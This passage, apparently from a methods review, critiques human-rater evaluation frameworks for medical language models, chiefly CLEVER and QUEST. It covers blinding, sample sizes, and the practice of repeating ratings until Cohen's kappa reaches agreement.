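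Newer frameworks for medical language models give more practical advice on ratings. Yang and colleagues call for clear definitions of each quality, a description of each score and better guidance for raters, after finding that studies used "usefulness" to mean several different things. CLEVER uses blinded raters, random order and new test cases, and checks whether doctors give the same answers after a break. Blinding keeps the doctors from favouring a model by name, but John Snow Labs, which produced the paper and trained the winning model, still chose the tasks.

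QUEST, the framework by Tam and colleagues, recommends at least 130 samples and six evaluators for clinical uses. These numbers come from the upper range of earlier studies, not from a calculation of the sample size needed to detect a preference. A sample of 130 cases is more than enough to detect a preference of 70% but too small for one of 60%. QUEST and CLEVER cover AI answers in general, so researchers who study explanations still have to add wrong predictions, a control explanation and a measure of decisions.

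QUEST advises evaluators who disagree to discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and repeat the ratings until they agree, for example until Cohen's kappa reaches 0.7. This works well for questions with a right answer, such as whether a cited article exists. For ratings of helpfulness, it can hide a real difference in what cardiologists and geriatricians find helpful, and the final kappa is mainly a result of repeating the ratings until the evaluators agreed.
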